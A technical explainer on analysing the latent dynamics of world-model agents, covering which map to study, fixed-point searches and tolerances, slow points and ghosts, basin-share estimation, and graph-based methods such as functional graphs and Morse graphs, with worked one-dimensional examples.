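# Measuring the geometry of an agent's latent space: attractor basins, transition fields and distance-based coherence

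## Latent states, latent dynamics and the choice of map to study

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. Many agents learn a world model, a group of neural networks that predicts how the environment will change and how that change depends on the agent's action. Many of these models compress each observation into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers and predict the next vector. These vectors form the latent space. Each situation the agent meets is a point in this space, and a prediction maps one point to another.

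Researchers measure the shape of this space in several ways. They can let the model predict repeatedly and see where the point settles, which gives attractors and their basins. They can record the direction and distance each point moves in one step, which gives a transition field (the name isn't standard, and papers use others for much the same thing). They can also check whether distances between points follow distances in the world, which measures distance-based coherence. These measurements come from separate literatures and don't form a standard set. For the first two, at least, researchers must first identify exactly what moves the point.

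### An agent in two rooms

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an environment small enough to describe in full. A dot moves in two rooms separated by a wall with one door. The agent sees the rooms from above as a 64 by 64 pixel image with two layers, one for the dot and one for the walls. Its action is a pair of numbers that give the dot's displacement. In a test, the dot starts at a random place and has 200 steps to come within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room.

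The encoder, E, is a network that turns an observation o into a latent state z:

z = E(o)

The transition model, F, takes a latent state and an action to the latent state one step later:

z′ = F(z, a)

Researchers also call F the predictor, the dynamics model or the latent dynamics. E and F together make up the world model. Some definitions are broader. The one in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes predictions of the next observation and the reward, and the two-room model makes neither.

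Training compares F's output with the encoding of the actual next image and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. This procedure alone has a useless solution, in which E maps every image to the same vector and F leaves that vector unchanged. Sobal and colleagues add terms to the training loss to prevent this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who trained a later model on a version of the same environment, do the same in *LeWorldModel*. A collapsed model would have an attractor that every encoded image reaches at once, so an attractor alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

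The image holds 8,192 numbers, but the wall and the door never move, so the dot's two coordinates determine the whole image. The latent state in LeWorldModel has 192 coordinates. The encoded images therefore cover only a two-dimensional, possibly crumpled sheet inside a 192-dimensional space, and most of that space corresponds to no image. F still returns an output there, so anyone who applies F many times has to check whether the point has left the sheet.

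The agent also needs a way to choose actions. A policy, π, is a rule or network that maps a latent state to an action, a = π(z). The two-room agents have no policy network. They encode an image of the goal, use F to predict the results of many action sequences, and pick the sequence whose predicted states come closest to the encoded goal. Sobal and colleagues sum the distance over all predicted steps, while Maes and colleagues count only the last one. After acting for a while, the agent takes in a new image and plans again.

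A rollout is a sequence of predicted latent states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model produces. In an ordinary rollout, the encoder runs once, at the start, and F then runs repeatedly on its own output. Prediction errors accumulate unless new observations arrive along the way to correct the latent state.

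### Memory and chance in the Dreamer agents

Two-Rooms is an easy world because one image shows everything and the same action in the same place always has the same effect. If the camera showed only the dot's room, the agent would have to remember the other one. If the door opened and shut at random, the agent would have to allow for both possibilities. The recurrent state-space model has one part for remembering and another for handling randomness. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model for an agent called PlaNet, and the Dreamer family of agents also uses it.

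The latent state in this model is a pair, (h, s). The deterministic part, h, carries the memory. A recurrent network computes it from the previous pair and the action, h′ = H(h, s, a). The stochastic part, s, represents what is uncertain to the agent and is sampled from a probability distribution. When an image is available, the encoder computes this distribution from h and the image; otherwise, a second network predicts it from h alone. Training pulls the two distributions towards each other, so that the prediction from h alone comes to resemble the encoder's distribution.

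Hafner and colleagues found that both the deterministic and the random parts of the model were crucial for planning. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. In a purely random model, it is difficult to carry information across many steps. The model could in theory preserve information by setting some of its variances to zero, but training may not find this solution.

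This design complicates measurement. The same image can map to different points in the latent space, depending on what came before it. (In Ha and Schmidhuber's older world model, as Oh explains, the encoder saw only the current image, so this problem did not arise.) And because s is sampled at random, the model does not map a point to a definite next point unless the sample is replaced with a fixed value, such as the mean. The transition model can also use past states. The predictor in LeWorldModel takes only the current latent state as input in the two-room environment, but it takes the last three in two harder environments, so the state that evolves there is a stack of three vectors.

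### Four maps

Attractors and basins are defined for a map, meaning a rule that takes a point and returns another point determined by the first alone. F also needs an action, so it is not such a map. There are several ways to turn F into one, and researchers use "latent dynamics" or similar phrases for at least four different resulting maps.

| Map | Rule | What has to be specified |
|---|---|---|
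| Fixed-action map | z → F(z, a), with the same a at every step | the action |
| Policy map | z → F(z, π(z)) | the policy, and its goal if it has one |
| Constant-input map | h → H(h, x), with the same x at every step | the input x to the recurrent network, often zero |
| Round-trip map | z → E(D(z)) | a decoder D, which turns latent states back into observations |

The constant-input map comes from work that reverse-engineers trained recurrent networks, often text classifiers. (In the table, x stands for everything that enters the network from outside h.) *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) defines a fixed point for a given input as a state that the update leaves unchanged, and then sets the input to zero. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) describes the full procedure, which is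 to find the fixed points under constant input, approximate the network by a linear system around each, and then study how changing inputs deflect the behaviour. The last step is important for agents because their inputs rarely stay constant.

*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) obtains a vector field with attractors by repeatedly decoding and re-encoding, with no extra training. This round-trip map includes no actions and no passage of time, so the field shows how a reconstruction drifts, not how anything in an environment moves.

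### One agent, with and without an attractor

An idealised two-room agent shows how much these maps can differ. If training went perfectly, z is the position of the dot and F(z, a) = z + a away from the walls.

Hold the action at zero. Then F(z, 0) = z, every point is a fixed point, and none of them draws its neighbours in, so there is no attractor. Now let a policy choose the action, and let it move the dot half of the remaining way to a goal g in the same room: π(z) = (g − z)/2. The policy map is

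z′ = z + (g − z)/2 = (z + g)/2

The distance to the goal halves at every step, so a dot that starts 32 pixels away is one pixel away after five steps. The goal attracts every point in the room. F is the same function in both cases. The attractor comes from the policy, and a new goal would move it without changing any weights in the world model.

Even the fixed-action map depends on the choice of action. Under "one pixel to the right", the dot never rests in the open room. It eventually meets a wall and stops, so the whole wall is an attractor.

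A perfect decoder gives E(D(z)) = z, so the round-trip map has no attractor either. But if the decoder has a small flaw and draws the dot a tenth closer to the room's centre c than it should, then E(D(z)) = c + 0.9(z − c), and c attracts every point. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original distance is left. No dot in the environment drifts to the centre, and F does not predict that one will.

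The constant-input map needs an agent with memory, which can be a single number m that keeps a fading trace of sideways movement, m′ = m/2 + x, where x is the latest displacement. Under zero input, m shrinks to zero, which is an attractor. If the dot instead paces one pixel right and one pixel left, m eventually alternates between 2/3 and −2/3, so the agent never settles at the zero-input attractor while it paces.

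### Which map the agent runs

An acting agent strictly runs none of the four maps, because it receives a new observation at every step or every few steps. The policy map is the closest. In a Dreamer agent, as Oh describes it, the encoder combines the new image with h to produce s, the policy picks an action from the pair, and the recurrent network updates h. The environment's real response replaces the model's prediction. Maes and colleagues write that such a policy no longer requires the world model after training. That is true of the predictive half, but the encoder and the recurrent update still run at every step, so the geometry of the space still affects what the agent does. The policy map itself runs during Dreamer's training, when the agent practises on rollouts without observations.

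When an agent plans, it runs F with a different action at each step. The fixed-action map is the special case in which a candidate plan repeats one action throughout. We can also get a policy map by treating the planner as a policy whose action is the first step of the best plan. This works for PlaNet and for the agent of Sobal and colleagues, which replan at every step. It works less well for LeWorldModel, where the agent carries out all five planned actions before observing again, so most of its actions depend on a state it has already left.

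The planning horizon is also short. The LeWorldModel agent plans five model steps ahead (25 environment steps) and was trained on sequences of four frames, whereas attractors describe behavior after arbitrarily many steps. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also be perfect over many steps, but that when a model's capacity is limited, the best one-step predictor is in general not the best long-range predictor. Training therefore does little to directly constrain the state after a thousand applications of F, and the agent may never depend on that state.

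In agents with a recurrent update, the update runs all the time, but the input keeps changing. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) describes agents with a recurrent core that learned to follow a smell through simulated moving air. Their activity fell into two distinct regimes, which went with different kinds of behaviour. These regimes appeared while the smell came and went, which does not establish whether the same networks would have two attractors under constant input.

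Agents do not use the round-trip map to act or plan. PlaNet's decoder provides a training signal, but the planner does not use it, and LeWorldModel's decoder is used only to visualize the latent states. The policy map is therefore the natural choice for a claim about what an agent will do, and a paper that reports on another map should explain why.

### What a shape in latent space could mean

Even once the map is specified, the shape of the latent dynamics still needs explaining. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) gives an example in which the latent dynamics misrepresent the real system, which moves around a circle and has resting points at two opposite places. The encoder maps the circle onto a line, which requires cutting the circle somewhere. One resting point remains in the latent dynamics, at least approximately. At the other, near the cut, the latent dynamics push the state onwards.

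A latent space can also represent the environment faithfully and still not help the agent much. Maes and colleagues tested how well a linear read-out recovers the dot's position from the latent state in the two-room environment. Its correlation with the true position was 0.996 for LeWorldModel and 0.824 for DINO-WM, which uses a ready-made image encoder, although a non-linear read-out recovered the position almost perfectly for DINO-WM too. DINO-WM still planned better in this environment. Since LeWorldModel's latent state contained the position, Maes and colleagues suspect that its transition model or the planning procedure caused its weaker planning. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, makes the general point that a state can be good enough for predicting observations and still drop distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

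One part of the problem allows for proof. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) takes the encoder and the latent map as known and the real system as unknown, and states a condition under which an attractor of the latent map guarantees an attractor of the real system. It is harder to infer what an agent has learned from a shape in its latent space. Two basins in the latent space of a two-room agent could mean that the agent has learned that there are two rooms, but a policy that heads straight for the goal, and gets stuck against the wall whenever it starts on the far side, would also produce two basins.

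## Fixed points, attractors and basins

Once we have chosen a map, we can apply it over and over and see where a state ends up. A single number is enough to show most of what can happen. Take the map

f(z) = 1.25z − 0.25z³

on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. A fixed point is a state that the map sends to itself. Setting f(z) = z gives 0.25z(1 − z²) = 0, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1.

Each step multiplies a nearby state's distance from a fixed point by about the slope of f at that point. The slope is 1.25 − 0.75z², which is 0.5 at −1 and 1, and 1.25 at 0. Near −1 and 1, the distance roughly halves at every step, so both points are stable. Near 0, it grows by about a quarter, so 0 is unstable.

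A state that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.248, 0.306, 0.376, 0.456 and then 0.547. It reaches 0.935 after ten steps and 0.990 after thirteen. Every other positive starting state also goes to 1, and every negative one goes to −1.

An attractor is a state or set of states that all sufficiently close states converge to, and its basin is the set of all states that converge to it. In this example, the attractors are −1 and 1, and their basins meet at 0, which belongs to neither basin.

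A basin can consist of separate pieces. On a wider interval, the same formula sends 2.4 to −0.456 and from there towards −1, so part of the basin of −1 lies on the far side of the basin of 1. States beyond 3 diverge to infinity and have no attractor.

An attractor can also be a cycle that the state keeps repeating, called a limit cycle. If we flip the sign of the map, so that z goes to −f(z), then 1 goes to −1 and −1 goes to 1. Every starting point in the original interval except 0 ends up alternating between these two values. In a space with more dimensions, a limit cycle may look more like a closed loop.

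### Stability in many dimensions

A latent state has many coordinates, so a matrix replaces the slope. The Jacobian J lists how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes a little. A small displacement δ from a fixed point becomes approximately Jδ after one step. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the displacement by a number λ, called the eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. The fixed point is stable if every λ has absolute value below 1, and unstable if any has absolute value above 1. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the linear approximation does not determine whether the fixed point is stable.

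Most unstable fixed points of interest are saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. If we add a second coordinate w to the example and halve it at every step, the point (0, 0) becomes a saddle with eigenvalues 1.25 and 0.5. States on the line z = 0 converge to the saddle, and that line is the border between the two basins.

Trained networks also have borders between basins. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Short pulses of +1 or −1 arrived on three input channels, and each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. With the pulses off, the network had 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test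 whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak chose one change of memory and increased the pulse from zero to full strength in small steps. The state passed closer to a saddle with each step, until it crossed to the attractor for the new memory.

A fixed point can be informative even if the network's state stays away from it. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to set the frequency. For each frequency, the state followed a loop around an unstable fixed point. The state was far from that point while the network ran, yet the rotation rate they computed from the point's eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency.

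A continuous attractor is a line, a sheet or some other unbroken set of fixed points that attracts as a whole. A state pushed off the set returns to it, but a state moved along the set stays in its new place, so no single point is an attractor. The eigenvalues are 1 along the set and smaller in the other directions. The idealised two-room agent would have a continuous attractor under zero action if F also pulled stray latent states back to the sheet of encoded images.

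*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to a continuous attractor in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

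How long such a line preserves information depends on the eigenvalues. The time constant of a direction is 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. For a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 steps and the next two about 100. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a displacement along the slowest direction keeps about 84% of its size, so the line loses little information within one review. A displacement along the next two directions keeps about 17%.

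### The standard search for fixed points

Nobody can solve F(h) = h by hand for a network with hundreds of units. The standard numerical search comes from *Opening the Black Box*, which the journal *Neural Computation* published in 2013. Sussillo and Barak wrote it for networks that run in continuous time. In the form that suits a step-by-step map, it goes like this:

1. Hold the input constant. Sussillo and Barak switched the pulses off for the memory network, but kept the frequency command on for the sine network, because each command gives a different map with its own fixed points.
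2. Run the network on its task, record the states it visits, and pick many of them as starts. Sussillo and Barak used 600 for the memory network. Later work on text classifiers used 10,000 in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* and more than 25,000 in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*.
3. From each start, adjust h, with the network's weights frozen, to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖². This is half the squared length of one step.
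4. Keep the results whose q falls below a chosen tolerance.
5. Merge results that lie so close together that they are probably the same point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and read off its stability from the eigenvalues.

Running the map forwards would find stable fixed points more easily, but it would almost never find a saddle. In the one-number example, f moves a start at 0.2 away from 0, while the search moves it towards 0 because the steps of f get shorter in that direction. We therefore can't read basin sizes from a fixed-point search. If the starts are spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5 and the minimisation takes small steps downhill, about 38% of searches end at 0, although only the start at exactly 0 stays there under f.

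The search can also stop at a point that isn't a fixed point. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h) − h), where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when F(h) = h, but also when (J − I)ᵀ maps a non-zero step F(h) − h to zero. Sussillo and Barak expected that, in recurrent networks, most local minima that are not fixed points would be of this second kind. The tolerance in step 4 is meant to separate them from fixed points.

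Searching from more starting points can find more fixed points, but does not guarantee finding them all. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* describes an alternative that aims to solve the fixed-point equations globally. When a network has many fixed points, it is also hard to choose which one to linearise around, as Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*.

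Finding many fixed points is also not evidence that a network has learned. In *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space*, Wang and Huang (2024) studied untrained networks with random connections. When the connections are weak, the only fixed point is the state with all activity at zero. Above a critical connection strength, the activity becomes chaotic and the number of unstable fixed points rises sharply.

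The connections between fixed points are more informative than the points alone. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on the three-bit memory task, using four architectures and two activation functions. They released the state 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. This gives a graph with an arrow from each saddle to the attractors it feeds. The graphs were very similar across architectures, although the shapes of the paths through state space differed systematically. The agreement is partly a result of selection, because they left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one, which was less than 10% of the population. Grid methods build a related graph from cells that cover a whole region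 of the space, so they don't depend on a list of fixed points.

### What the tolerance decides

In the one-number example, q stays below 0.0047 everywhere between −1 and 1, so a search with a tolerance of 0.005 would accept every point in that interval and report a continuous attractor where there are only three separate fixed points.

Published tolerances are much stricter, but the same number can allow steps of different lengths. The intent-detection paper and the 2019 paper on sentiment both use 10⁻⁸, but the first halves the squared length of the step, as above, while the second divides it by the number of units. In a network of 256 units, a step could be about 11 times as long and still meet the sentiment paper's tolerance. That paper reports similar results for other thresholds. The fixed-point finder in canns, a current software package, has a default tolerance of 10⁻¹². Wang and Huang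 set limits on speed instead, calling a point fixed if its speed is below 10⁻⁶ and slow if its speed is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

The tolerance is easier to judge as a distance over the time that the network runs. A point that just passes the intent-detection test moves by 0.00014 per step, which would add up to 0.14 over 1,000 steps at that speed. The attractors in that study lay roughly four units from the origin, and queries to a voice assistant are far shorter than 1,000 words, so for this network the difference between a fixed point and a point that passes the test hardly matters. It could matter for an agent that runs for 100,000 steps. The contextual-processing paper uses a relative criterion, under which a slow point is good enough if the step at that point is much smaller than the change that the Jacobian predicts for the displacements under study, because the linear approximation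 is then still useful.

### Slow points and ghosts

Training rarely requires an exact fixed point. A network trained to hold a value for 100 steps has almost no extra loss if the value would fade over 10,000. An exact continuous attractor is also fragile, because it needs eigenvalues of exactly 1 and a slight change in the weights will usually move them. Sussillo and Barak add that slow points, states that the network moves very little, can guide the paths around them without being fixed, and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. They therefore searched for slow points as well as fixed points.

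Sussillo and Barak's best example is a network of 100 units that receives pulses of varying size at random times and has to output the average of the last two. The network needs to remember two numbers, and a designer might build in a sheet of fixed points for this. Training instead produced a sheet of slow points with only two exact fixed points on it. One of these is stable along the sheet, and the other is a saddle. Sussillo and Barak ran the network from points on the sheet for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial, to make the slow drift visible.

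A list of this network's attractors would include a stable point that represents one particular pair of numbers, but it would not show how the network stores all the other pairs. The network stores them on a sheet made almost entirely of points that are not fixed. This sheet is fairly robust. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights, the output drifted and the speed at every point on the sheet increased, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place. At the noise level they examined most closely, the mean squared error of the output was still below 0.01.

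A ghost is a region where states still move slowly after a change in the map has removed a fixed point there. Adding 0.1 to the example, so that z goes to f(z) + 0.1, makes the fixed points at −1 and 0 merge and disappear. Every start in the interval now goes to a single attractor near 1.16. But around −0.58, where the two fixed points met, the map moves the state by only about 0.004 per step, so a state that starts at −1 takes about 70 steps to get past 0. After 30 steps it is near −0.6 and hardly moving, and anyone who stopped there might report a second attractor.

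In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) calculate how long such a passage takes. Close to a ghost, in continuous time, the state moves along one direction according to dκ/dt = r + κ², where κ is the position along that direction and r measures how far the system is past the point where the fixed points vanished. For small r, the delay is proportional to 1/√r, so dividing r by four roughly doubles the delay. A network can use this delay as a timer. Dinc and colleagues found ghosts in networks trained on working-memory tasks, and in their simplest networks the ghosts appeared just before performance suddenly improved.

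Papers define "slow point" and "ghost" differently. Dinc and colleagues define a slow point as a local minimum of speed where the speed is not zero, and call it a ghost only if all other directions are stable, so that nearby states flow into the slow passage. Sussillo and Barak call any local minimum a ghost if its q is above the optimiser's tolerance. They use "slow point" for any sufficiently slow state, whether or not it is a minimum, which is also the sense used here.

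### Estimating basin shares

We can find a basin from the map's formula in one dimension, but in 192 dimensions researchers usually have to sample. They draw starting points from some distribution, run the map from each until it settles, and record the fraction that end at each attractor, which is called the attractor's basin share.

If the n starts are independent and the true share is p, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 starts and a share of 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points. Small basins are a bigger problem because the sample can miss them completely, so finding two attractors doesn't show that there are only two. If a basin holds 0.1% of the starting distribution, the chance that 1,000 starts all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 starts.

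The formula assumes independent starts, but states from the same episode are not independent. Suppose 1,000 starts come from 20 episodes of 50 steps each, and all the states in an episode lead to the same attractor. The sample then carries about as much information as 20 independent starts, and the standard error for a share of 50% is 11 points instead of 1.6. It is safer to draw one start per episode or to compute the standard error from whole episodes.

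More starts do not help if the runs are too short. If every run stopped after 30 steps, the ghost near −0.58 would be counted as an attractor with its own basin share. One safeguard is to run a subset of the starts ten times as long and check whether any of them end up somewhere else. Another is to compute q and the eigenvalues at each supposed attractor, since a ghost will usually fail one of these tests.

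The share also depends on how the starts are chosen. With starts spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the attractors of f get 50% each. With starts spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5, the attractor at 1 gets 75%, although the map and its basins are the same. In a latent space, "spread evenly" has no fixed meaning, because stretching the coordinates changes which starts are evenly spread. The most sensible starts are usually states that the agent visits. A share is hard to interpret unless the paper names the distribution of starts.

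### Attractors in a navigation agent

*Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020) applied these methods to a small agent navigating a square arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent could see only the eight cells around it and moved in one of four directions at each step. The reward was in one of two places, and a context signal indicated which. A recurrent network, with 512 units by default, received the agent's observation and previous action and estimated the value of each possible next action. The agent had no predictive world model like Dreamer's.

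Xu and Barak trained the internal weights of some networks on random walks, with no reward. They trained some of these mainly to output the agent's position (PosNet) and others to output which wall the agent had last touched (MemNet), and left a separate group untrained (RandNet). They then froze the internal weights of every network and trained only the output weights for each navigation task.

Xu and Barak needed a constant input to see where the agent's internal state would settle, but the agent had no action for staying put, so they used the average of all four actions. They recorded internal states while the agent moved around and let each one relax under this averaged input. In the terms used earlier, this is a constant-input map, but the agent never receives this input in a real step.

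The PosNet states settled onto roughly four smooth sheets of slow points, one for each wall the agent might have touched last. Within each sheet, nearby places in the arena had nearby states. The MemNet states gathered at four separate points, one per wall, which held little information about the agent's position, and they moved even more slowly than the PosNet states. RandNet seemed to have no slow points.

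These differences matched the agents' performance. PosNet agents did better when Xu and Barak put obstacles in the arena, where knowing the position helps. MemNet agents did better when the arena was stretched and a rule like "follow this wall, then turn" still worked. One PosNet agent scored 0.73 with a randomly placed bar in the way, but −0.36 in arenas stretched in both directions, on a scale where a failed trial counts as −1. The internal weights of each network were frozen before task training, so that training can't have produced the attractors, and they plausibly helped cause the difference in performance. However, pre-training changed the whole network, and Xu and Barak did not test the effect of altering the attractors alone.

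Xu and Barak also had to choose how long to let the states relax, and they based the choice on decoding accuracy. For each number of relaxation steps, they decoded the agent's position on new paths by comparing its internal state with the 15 nearest relaxed states, whose positions they knew. For PosNet, the accuracy started to fall at around 25 steps, and they concluded that further relaxation leads to irrelevant fixed points.

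It is reasonable to pick the relaxation time at which position is easiest to decode, but then we should not give too much weight to the finding that the resulting sheet encodes position. The contrast between PosNet and MemNet is better evidence, and so is the difference in speed between these networks and RandNet. The relaxation time can also affect what kind of attractor we seem to find. When Xu and Barak repeated the analysis with an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, the MemNet version showed slow regions instead of separate points after 10 or 20 steps. They suspected that separate points would have appeared with more time.

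A stricter analysis would have run the PosNet states until they stopped changing, then computed the basins of the fixed points they reached. The result would have been correct but not very useful for this network, because much of the information about position would probably have been lost by then, and states from quite different places could have shared a basin. This loss would not have affected the agent, because each real step brings a real action and a new view of the surrounding cells. The agent had up to 120 steps to reach the reward, so 25 steps is well within the length of a trial, but it never took any steps under the averaged input.

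The same caution applies to the LeWorldModel agent, which plans five model steps ahead. If its latent dynamics behaved like f, a state that started at 0.2 would be at 0.547 when the planner compared it with the goal. The state would be moving towards the attractor at 1 but would only be about halfway there. The attractor that a state eventually reaches matters more for an agent whose recurrent state runs for thousands of steps without a reset, especially if its input hardly changes. A paper that reports basins should also report how many steps the states took to settle, so that readers can compare this with how long the agent runs.

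## Basins computed on a graph, and when they carry over to the real system

Sampling can miss small basins, but if an environment has finitely many states, we can follow every state instead. Suppose the policy always picks its highest-scoring action, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Each state then has exactly one successor, and drawing an arrow from each state to its successor gives a functional graph. Because there are finitely many states, any path along the arrows eventually returns to a state it has already visited and repeats from then on. So every attractor is either a single state that leads to itself or a cycle, and every state belongs to exactly one basin.

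### Every state of a grid world

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, drew these graphs for agents that had learned to reach goals. The main environment is an 8 by 8 grid. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, stays where it is if it runs into a wall, and gets a reward only at the goal. A small neural network takes the coordinates of a cell and a goal and estimates the cell's value for that goal. After training, the agent always takes the move that leads to the cell with the highest estimate, so each goal gives a different map and graph. Dash trained 20 networks in each of five settings and obtained 7,760 graphs. The settings included a 12 by 12 grid, a grid with a narrow passage and two variations in training.

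In the main setting, the agents reached the goal from 44% of starts on average, with individual networks ranging from 26% to 67%. In the graphs, some failed paths end at a spurious fixed point, a cell other than the goal where the agent stays forever. Since every action is an attempt to move, this can only happen where the preferred action runs into a wall. Other failed paths end in a cycle. Because every move is reversible, a cycle here contains only two cells, unless two cells have exactly the same estimated value. The agent steps onto a local peak of the estimated value, has no action for staying there, steps off and then steps back on.

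Dash also sorted the graphs by the sizes of their basins. In 54.1% of them, a competing basin larger than the goal's held at least half of all states, and the agents succeeded from 7% of starts on average. In another 24.5%, the states were split among several basins, and the average success was 24%. The goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the states in 17.4% of the graphs, where the average success was 94%. The remaining 4.0% fitted none of these descriptions. The differences in success follow largely from the definitions, since an agent that starts outside the goal's basin can't reach the goal. The more informative result is that a single large competitor was over twice as common as a split among several basins.

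Dash also uses a test that takes less computation, which measures the fraction of cells next to the goal from which the agent steps into it. If the fraction is zero, no path from elsewhere can reach the goal, because every path has to enter through a neighbour. In the main setting, 92% of the goals with a fraction of one half or less had a success rate below 25% (precision), and the test identified 93% of all goals with success rates that low (recall). But a fraction of one does not guarantee success. When Dash trained the networks on the total reward of whole episodes instead of updating the estimates step by step, goals with a fraction of one had an average success rate of only 59%, because many distant states led elsewhere.

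These basins are made up of environment states, not latent states, because the graph's nodes are grid cells. Two networks that choose the same moves would produce the same graph, however different their hidden layers are. Dash notes that continuous states would require an approximate graph.

### From cells to a Morse graph

A latent space has infinitely many points, so we divide it into cells and draw arrows between the cells. Two points in the same cell may end up in different cells, so one cell can have several arrows. The procedure has four steps:

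1. Divide the region of interest into closed cells, so that neighbouring cells share their borders.
2. Find each cell's image, which is the set of points that the map sends it to, and draw an arrow to every cell that the image touches.
3. Merge all cells that can reach one another along the arrows.
4. Keep the merged groups, and the single cells with an arrow to themselves, as nodes. Draw an arrow between two nodes if a path leads from one to the other.

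The result is a Morse graph. A node with no arrow to another node contains an attractor. A cell belongs to the basin of such a node if every path from the cell leads there, and is undecided if it can reach more than one such node.

We can do this by hand for the map from the previous section, f(z) = 1.25z − 0.25z³, with six cells of width 0.5 between −1.5 and 1.5. The table gives the three cells on the positive side, and the negative side mirrors it.

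| Cell | Image | Cells that the image touches |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.594] | [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.594, 1] | [0.5, 1], [1, 1.5] |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.076] | [0.5, 1], [1, 1.5] |

The outer two cells on the positive side can reach only each other, so they form an attractor node, which contains the attractor at 1. The outer two on the negative side form another, which contains the attractor at −1. The middle two cells can reach each other and both attractor nodes, so they stay undecided. The Morse graph has three nodes, with arrows from the middle one to the other two. It correctly shows two attractors, but it leaves a third of the interval undecided, although every point there except 0 converges to one of the attractors.

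Smaller cells reduce the undecided part, which shrinks to a sixth of the interval with twelve cells of width 0.25. But the Morse graph now has seven nodes, and four of them contain nothing that recurs. For example, the cell [0.25, 0.5] has an arrow to itself because f moves some of its points by less than the width of the cell, yet every point in it eventually leaves. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* checks nodes with a topological quantity called the Conley index. A non-trivial index proves that the node contains a set of states that the map sends onto itself. A trivial index is inconclusive, but if the node disappears when we divide its cells further, it contained no such set.

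### The cost of a safe margin

We can rarely compute the image of a whole cell under a neural network. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) computes only where the cell's corners go and draws a ball around each result. Each ball has radius Ld/2, where d is the cell's diagonal and L is an upper bound on how much the map can stretch distances. Every point in the cell is within d/2 of a corner, so its image lies in one of the balls. If L is a true bound, the graph has an arrow for every actual transition between cells, but usually has extra arrows too.

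The extra arrows can make separate attractors indistinguishable. In the example, L is 1.25 and d is 0.5, so the radius is 0.31. The corner at 0.5 goes to 0.594, and the ball around that point reaches down to 0.28, which adds an arrow from [0.5, 1] back to [0, 0.5]. With the mirror-image arrow on the other side, all six cells can reach one another, so the graph has only one node and doesn't show the two attractors. Separating them again requires smaller cells. With 24 cells, the graph has both attractors and leaves the middle quarter of the interval undecided.

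Vieira and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they applied the method to a humanoid robot. Doubling L reduced recall for successful starts from 91% to 56%, and doubling it again reduced recall to 48%, while precision rose only from 91% to 92%.

### Robots, from full states and from images

MORALS predicts whether a robot's controller will succeed from a given starting state. It trains an encoder, a decoder and a latent map on recorded trajectories. The latent map takes no action as input because it learns the behaviour of the robot and its controller together. It is therefore a learned version of the policy map, and a different controller needs a new model. Vieira and colleagues build the graph only from cells that contain encoded data and their immediate neighbours, which keeps the analysis close to states the robot can be in. They then group the nodes into success, failure and undecided.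 For the humanoid, this reduced a graph of twelve nodes to three.

The experiments covered four systems, each with a two-dimensional latent space: a pendulum (4 numbers in the full state), a pole balancing on a cart (5), a simulated humanoid that has to stand up (67), and a real robot hand that pushes a cube with three fingers (96).

Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the states with images in *V-MORALS*. One image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so their encoder takes a short sequence of frames, each reduced to a black-and-white silhouette. They tried two and three latent dimensions. The table gives the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

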